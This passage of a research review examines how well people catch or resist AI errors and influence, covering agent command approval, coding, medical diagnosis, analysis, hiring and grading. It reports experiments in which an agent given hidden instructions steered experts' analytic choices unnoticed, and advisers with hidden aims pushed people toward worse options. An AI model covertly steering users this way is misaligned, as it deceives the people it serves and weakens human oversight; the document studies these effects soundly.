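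The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Someone who approves everything quickly may also get through more requests, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Some of the decline could therefore reflect which testers reached 50 requests rather than fatigue.

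The catch rate may also differ from 13.6% among developers working on their own projects. The testers did not own the code, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A developer who has spent months on a project knows which files matter and has a strong reason to read a command that might delete them. This suggests that the catch rate would be higher in real work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and they had not had months to get used to clicking "approve", so the rate in real work could also be lower. Users approve 97% of such requests in real sessions, but most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't show how often users catch the harmful ones.

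The comparison leaves out false overrides, because Anthropic gives no figures from this experiment for how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain a change to it. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is very large and would probably persist in a fairer test with the same kind of command.

It is less clear whether the result would hold for a different kind of error. The researchers chose commands that were obviously dangerous. Many of an agent's actions are mistakes only because they differ from what the user wanted, such as running a valid command that deletes the wrong customer's records, and the user may be the only one who can tell. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

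### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that take more work to find. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that, for each person, its code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a silent error in two.

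Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before submitting their work. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, and the code with silent errors passed them. To find these errors, participants had to read the code, think about the requirements or design their own tests.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error (79%).

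Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two errors without a targeted test. So they did more checking than the rules required in all but six tasks. The largest number of failures came afterwards, in 23 tasks where participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

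One task involved adding up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge exposed the error. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount did, because the balance should have been zero and was not. To find the error, a participant had to suspect refunds in particular or read the relevant lines closely. In five tasks, people had produced the evidence they needed but misread it.

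Asking staff whether they checked the output is a poor way for a supervisor to ensure good review, because most of these participants could honestly have said yes. A record of their activity would have been little better, because typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish those who found errors from those who missed them. Participants who found errors did spend a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

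They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error. Some of the extra time went into correcting the error and testing the correction, so the difference does not mean that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the missed errors.

Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports the view of Sterz and colleagues that an overseer needs to understand the situation she is judging. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that an employer should not assume the most enthusiastic user of a tool is the best person to review its work.

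A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors in tasks that came right after the agent had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this is right, a single success makes people less alert again. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

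The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the refund task and only 8% in another. Their rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results, but their confidence hardly changed. One participant said they had suspected a trap because of those results. This suggests that people can look harder when they expect an error, but employees do not usually have their work scored so often.

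### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Programmers can run code to see what it does, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis on a written case has to rely mainly on her own knowledge. Several recent experiments have tested whether that knowledge is enough to catch AI mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

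Three other physicians scored the reasoning in each answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores only in those three, it lowered them by about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation may therefore have been even larger.

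The result suggests that a course in AI literacy is not enough to protect people. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave all 72 of its doctors flawed advice from a newer ChatGPT model to test a remedy, so it does not provide a second estimate of the harm.

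*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations did more harm than correct ones did good. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to a news report by Solan (2026), *Study*, scores were 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct AI explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident. In the misled group, 70% of wrong answers were the option the AI had argued for, compared with 25% in the group without explanations.

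However, a score of 21% on a multiple-choice test is close to guessing. These students had not yet begun their main hospital training and did not know most of the answers. The trial shows that a fluent argument can sway people who have no opinion of their own, which differs from a qualified reviewer missing an error she could have caught. The result is more relevant to employers who ask junior staff to approve AI output in a field they are still learning.

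Doctors expect to think hard about a diagnosis, but they may be less suspicious when handling routine correspondence. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates.

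### How much protection experience gives

An older experiment on mammograms suggests that experienced radiologists catch more AI mistakes but still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

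A more recent pair of experiments seems to contradict this. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. The AI's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose the images so that each member of the public saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

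The written explanations had the largest effect on the public. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. A prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people with written explanations still gained the most on average. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the design that lowered accuracy most when the AI was wrong.

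The physicians, by contrast, remained accurate when the AI was wrong. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the physicians had a much harder task than the public. They had to name the condition themselves, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right about 80% of the time with good advice, so their accuracy could drop much more.

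The difference in difficulty cannot explain everything. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that medical students deferred more to wrong advice than physicians doing the same task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Experience probably protects people, though how much varies greatly between tasks.

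Scepticism about AI may not protect people from following its mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most of the physicians gave those patients more doses. Their views on the system's reliability and on AI in general made no difference to how much they gave. Supervisors may therefore gain very little by picking reviewers who say they distrust the tool.

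### Why some wrong answers are more convincing

Many tools now cite sources so that users can verify an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with such citations. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

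Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the most important ones for oversight, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The physicians acted reasonably, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But a wrong answer can also come with a source that appears to support it, and checking sources can then mislead the reviewer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been both more willing to see support in a source and more willing to change her mind.

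The 64.6% may also be higher than a hospital could expect, because every physician had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, both doctors and the public did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement.

The form of an AI's answer can matter as much as its sources. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The output included the model's own errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI in 25% to 31% of cases if they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% if they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

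The ranked list may have made radiologists less cautious, even though it shows that other diagnoses are possible, because it resembles the way doctors normally reason and so looks thorough. But each radiologist saw only 20 cases, and the model's accuracy implies that it was wrong in just four to seven of them, depending on the format. The model's errors also did not all fall on the same cases in each format, so the list may just have been wrong on cases where its first suggestion was especially tempting. Radiologists without any AI might have made some of the same mistakes, as the Spanish doctors did.

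Spitzer and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses overall, 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those made without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the skin experiments, where written explanations made the public perform worse, unless the readers' medical training explains the difference. A radiologist may be able to find the faulty step in an argument, while somebody without that training can only judge whether it sounds right.

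### Why the pair often does worse than its better half

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one of the best-known earlier experiments, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so. This finding is close to the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust AI too much.

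The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own impression and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If the same shadow on an image misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people could learn to avoid these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

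Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI in these experiments did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the shortfall was greatest in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

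The experiments in that review came out before mid-2023, so few of them involved the kind of language model that people now use at work. Later studies suggest that the pattern has lasted. Figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA alone correctly answered about 87.5% of 192 of their questions. With its help, the physicians correctly answered 82.6% of the full set, which was much better than they did alone but apparently worse than CORA. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of questions are not identical.

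Later work by Chanda and colleagues also helps to reconcile the findings that some radiologists ignored good advice and others followed bad advice, because it measured both mistakes in the same people. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore made each kind of mistake in just over a third of the cases where it was possible. Telling them to trust AI less would probably have led them to follow bad advice less often but ignore good advice more often.

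*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people's performance fell steeply. In signal detection terms, the difficulty was mainly a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell matching faces from different ones. A wrong prediction seems to make the photographs themselves harder to judge.

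### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

These experiments can establish causes. A hospital's records might show that doctors make more mistakes when its AI is wrong, but the AI tends to be wrong on difficult cases, where doctors would make more mistakes anyway. The trial in Pakistan avoids this problem because doctors were randomly chosen to receive the flawed advice and both groups had the same six cases. The advice is therefore the most likely reason for the difference in their scores.

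The catch rates are harder to apply to a particular workplace. They range from under 14% for the dangerous commands to about 65% for the physicians who had already given the right answer, and the rates for two errors within a single coding experiment were even further apart. An employer can conclude that people miss a large share of AI mistakes in many kinds of work, but to find the catch rate for its own loan officers, it would have to test them on the errors its own tool makes.

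Errors are also much more common in most experiments than at work. In Pakistan, the AI was wrong in half of the cases given to the doctors who received flawed advice, and two thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code. A participant who meets several errors in an hour has good reason to keep looking. The testers who approved commands met only one dangerous request per session, which is closer to ordinary work, and they had the lowest catch rate. The tasks were too different to show that rarity was the reason, but Bainbridge's argument about monitoring would predict that people catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

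Low stakes probably push the results the other way. Mistakes in the face-matching experiments harmed nobody, and the researchers suggest that people may agree with an AI more readily when they have so little reason to be careful. One participant in the programming study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would have checked more in serious work. A radiologist who knows that a patient may die has a reason to look again that a doctor reading a vignette lacks. But she also has other patients waiting, unlike a doctor in an experiment who has 75 minutes for six written cases.

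None of these experiments followed people long enough to show what habits they form. A radiologist who meets one wrong output every two days would see about a hundred in a working year. She might learn to recognise the tool's typical mistakes, which would raise her catch rate above a newcomer's. Or she might learn that the tool is nearly always right and stop looking closely. The fall from 17% to 5% within a single coding session makes the second outcome a real worry, but fifty requests in one afternoon are weak evidence of how someone would behave over a year of reading scans.

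## Experiments on judgement calls and fairness

Much professional work has no answer key, so no catch rate can be calculated. An analyst who studies whether a training scheme pays for itself has to decide which outcome to measure and which people to compare. Two competent analysts can choose differently without either making a mistake. If an AI tool steers an analyst towards one option, a colleague who checks her work for errors will find none, even if that option determined the result.

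*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) explains why this kind of influence is hard to detect. When many analyses are defensible, people's beliefs can affect which ones they try, how they read the early results and which one they report. AI agents can run many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply, which makes selective reporting easier. In the experiments, agents assigned a belief tended to pick a final analysis that supported it.

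Unfair treatment is hard to score for a different reason. Suppose a recruiter has to choose between a man and a woman with equally good applications. Either choice is acceptable, so no single decision shows bias. If she picks the man in 8 of 12 such pairs, that may be chance, because choosing by coin flip would favour the man at least 8 times out of 12 in about a fifth of cases. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a supervisor would need nearly 800 comparable pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a recruiter who picks the man 55% of the time.

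Experimenters avoid both problems by varying the AI's position at random. If the AI favours option A for half of the participants and option B for the rest, a difference between the groups' choices must come from the AI or from chance. This shows how much the AI influenced people, but not whether they were wrong to listen to it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. The practitioners had to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand the service or end it.

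The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. To find out whether the service had achieved this, the analysts had to make four decisions. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists these decisions and the final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
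| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to estimate the effect | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By production |

Another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Together, the choices could determine whether the service passed the board's test.

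For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, the agent received its side in hidden instructions, which also told it to remain honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned side.

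On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments. Because each analyst made only one recommendation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

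The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to expand or end the service using only the sides that the coin had assigned for the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and 50 people is a small sample for such a prediction. KIberblick points out that they also registered their main analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

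### Persuaded, or just going along

An analyst who follows the agent may have found its argument convincing, or may have had no preference and accepted the first reasonable suggestion. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 86% may therefore come from analysts who had no view of their own.

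This does not explain everything, because analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary changes of mind cannot account for the difference. Still, an opinion formed a few minutes earlier about a fictional cooperative is probably easier to give up than one defended for years.

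Afterwards, the analysts had to justify their choices. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures do not prove that the analysts were deceiving themselves. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. A good justification explains why a method suits the data, and an analyst who learned the argument from a textbook might not mention the textbook either. But a supervisor who reads such a justification cannot tell whether the analyst weighed both options or repeated the case for one. The analyst's confidence doesn't help the supervisor tell either, because analysts who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others.

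The harm from following the agent is less obvious, because both options were defensible and an analyst who accepted either one made no error. The board was still harmed, because it paid for an expert's judgement and received, in part, the result of a coin flip.

The experiment chose at random which side the agent favoured, but in ordinary use the agent may have its own preference. When the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams used that agent and usually followed it, their analyses would tend to agree, and a reader could mistake this agreement for ten independent confirmations. A second reviewer who uses the same model would add little protection.

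There is also evidence in the agent's favour. Eleven more analysts chose to do the task without AI, according to 新智元. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. These percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the analysts who worked without AI chose to, and they may have been less skilled or less motivated to begin with. Even so, the agent plausibly prevented mistakes, since much of the work was coding. An employer who banned it to protect the analysts' independence might get more varied judgements but also more errors.

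The influence may be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, whereas an agent without such instructions might present both. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the field, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agronomist who has measured farm productivity for a decade would probably have a firmer opinion about how to measure it.

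### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The EU AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests whether oversight provides this protection. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

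The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the part of applicants. Each participant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left them out. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

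Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The professionals with AI saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no detectable difference. They did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they favoured overall.

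| | Without AI | With the fair AI | With the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | Bias disappeared | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias remained | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI created discrimination against women, whereas the professionals had discriminated against men when they worked without AI. The fair AI corrected the gender bias but not the bias in favour of Germans. This may be because the professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender before they began, and so were less willing to give up their preference for Germans.

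Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. They also say that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The low rate of following the AI supports the first conclusion, but the results are more mixed on the second. The professionals' personal preferences affected their choices with AI, but no more strongly than without it. The simplest reading is that the professionals combined aversion with deference, keeping their own biases and adding some of the AI's.

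The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair ones. A real employer can face the same conflict between money and fairness if a discriminatory model predicts performance better than one that ignores gender and nationality. But the payments in the experiment were small, averaging €6.00 for professionals in hiring and €4.40 for those in banking, and nobody lost a real job or loan.

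Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops, where they described their role as representing their employer's perspective. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

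The thirteen volunteers' answers suggest a limit to what individual reviewers can do about discrimination, though so small a group cannot represent the whole profession. Sterz and colleagues list fitting intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and a loyal employee's intentions depend partly on what the company rewards. The Commission's EU Policy Lab drew a similar conclusion in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). It recommended moving from reliance on individual overseers to a system that addresses both human and AI bias. Such a system would regularly monitor outcomes and give decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

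### Résumés with a favoured race

A University of Washington experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to select candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Names and affinity group memberships indicated whether each candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés.

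Without AI, or with an AI that favoured no race, participants selected candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even when they thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant.

In one condition, participants took an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test measures how quickly a person links two ideas, in this case race and social status. Taking it made participants up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The test may have made them more aware of their assumptions. It may also have revealed what the experiment was about, giving them a reason to appear fair to the researchers. A recruiter who takes the test once a year might show no lasting change.

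### The same wrong mark under two labels

None of the three experiments shows whether people were deferring to AI in particular. A confident human colleague might have influenced the analysts just as much, since people tend to stay close to the first suggestion they hear from anyone. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated deference to AI from this general tendency by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label.

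Researchers showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, and told some that an AI had produced the score and others that a person had. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and the teachers could revise it. According to Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. It describes one exercise in which four of the five parts were ticked as correct, which should have earned an eight, but the score shown was five.

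The experiment is partly a test of catching errors, because a teacher could work out the right mark, and partly a test of fairness, because a mark that is too low harms a particular pupil. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the unfairness that remained after the teacher's revision. When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the score carried the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers typically left a pupil one mark short when they thought a colleague had graded the work, they would have left the pupil 1.22 marks short when they thought an AI had.

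The label made no statistically significant difference for scores that were too lenient. If teachers tended to trust machines in general, they should have left generous AI marks in place too. They may have been reluctant to lower a pupil's mark whoever had awarded it, in which case the label would have had little effect. Or they may have suspected a harsh colleague of being unkind or careless, but assumed that a harsh machine had applied the rules. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. A significant result for harsh marks and a non-significant one for lenient marks also do not prove that the label's effect differed between them.

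*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers who said they distrusted AI accepted its harsh mistakes anyway. The physicians who gave too many doses in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also acted against their own opinions.

### Why people defer in one experiment and resist in another

The hiring and lending professionals mostly decided for themselves, while the analysts and résumé screeners mostly followed the AI. Some differences between the experiments could explain this.

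| Participants | Form of the advice | What they had to go on besides the AI | How far they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Arguments in conversation | Two defensible options, usually no stated view | 86% of decisions |
| Hiring and lending professionals | Grades | Applicants who differed, and a list of their own preferences | About 55%, even with a large difference in grades |
| Résumé screeners | Recommended candidates | Candidates of similar quality | Up to 90% |
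| Teachers | A single mark | Work from which they could calculate the right mark | Corrected harsh marks less under an AI label |

The percentages measure slightly different things, so only the large differences between them matter.

**Strength of prior opinion.** People who have no reason to prefer one option can use advice to break the tie. The résumé screeners, who saw candidates of similar quality, and many of the analysts were in this position. The hiring and lending professionals, however, had stated which characteristics they cared about before they saw any applicants, and the researchers showed them a summary of their answers. Comparisons within the experiments also suggest that prior opinions limit the effect of advice. Analysts who had already taken the opposite side moved to the agent's option 60% of the time, compared with 86% overall. The fair AI changed the professionals' choices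 about gender but not about nationality, which they considered more important.

This is the best-supported explanation, although none of the experiments randomly assigned people to hold strong or weak opinions. Having an opinion seems to reduce deference without preventing it, since 60% is still a majority.

**Persuasive dialogue.** The analysts heard arguments and could discuss them, whereas the hiring and lending professionals saw plus and minus signs. A separate experiment suggests that conversation can strongly influence people's choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants an AI adviser for everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Two kinds of adviser had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they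 raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one kind helpful, and 79% the other.

In that experiment, one option was better by design, so following the adviser was a mistake, not a matter of taste. Strong deference doesn't require dialogue, because the résumé screeners, who had no debate with the AI, followed it as closely as the analysts did. To find out how much conversation adds, researchers would have to give two groups the same recommendation and let only one group discuss it.

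**Familiarity with the task.** In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science hiring assessment while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to accept finishing less, break the task into parts and examine the agent's output.

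The other experiments support this explanation less. Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the analysts. The teachers were doing work they do every week. In an older experiment that The Transmitter describes, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it.

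Expertise may help people spot technical faults more than faults of judgement. A data scientist can test whether a solution is valid, whoever proposed it, but has no such test for whether a cooperative should count small farms as heavily as large ones. This could explain why experts examined the agent's output more closely in one experiment but were no less open to influence in another, although a study of 20 people is weak evidence for it.

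**The effort of disagreeing.** The analysts' agent also wrote code, so accepting its option could save work, while rejecting it might mean explaining the alternative and checking new results. A hiring professional could choose either applicant with one click. The effort of disagreeing probably matters in ordinary office work, where people are short of time, but it cannot explain the résumé screeners' choices, because choosing other candidates would have taken hardly any extra effort.

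## Experiments on making review work better

In the experiments on judgement calls, people deferred less to the AI when they already had an opinion. Employers can use this by having reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's. Researchers have tested this remedy and several others, and most have helped in some experiments but not others.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who has to record her own reading of a scan before the tool shows its score can compare the two and see any disagreement. Her supervisor can see it too if the software keeps both answers. Researchers call this kind of requirement a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think before they can continue.

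*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises evidence that in one-off decisions, withholding the AI's recommendation or making people commit to a judgement before seeing it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this kind failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, whom supervisors presumably most want to reach.

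The main drawback is that a radiologist who reads the whole scan first saves little or no time by using the tool on that case. People also dislike being slowed down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, point out that in earlier research, users often found the designs that reduced overreliance most frustrating or cumbersome to use. An employer could limit both problems by requiring a prior judgement only in high-stakes cases or in a random sample.

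The method also works best when the answer is short. A doctor can write down a diagnosis in a few seconds, but nobody will draft a ten-page report to check the AI's.

### Prompts that force deliberation

For longer outputs, designers have tried asking reviewers questions that make them examine the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people on five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. In each task, participants saw the AI's plan and its draft. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no such questions.

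People given the assumptions questions accepted faulty work least often, and those given the what-if questions accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, neither group differed clearly from the group without questions; the only statistically clear difference was between the two groups that got questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions questions were less than half the odds without questions. This contradicts the raw averages, so the experiment gives employers little reason to add such questions.

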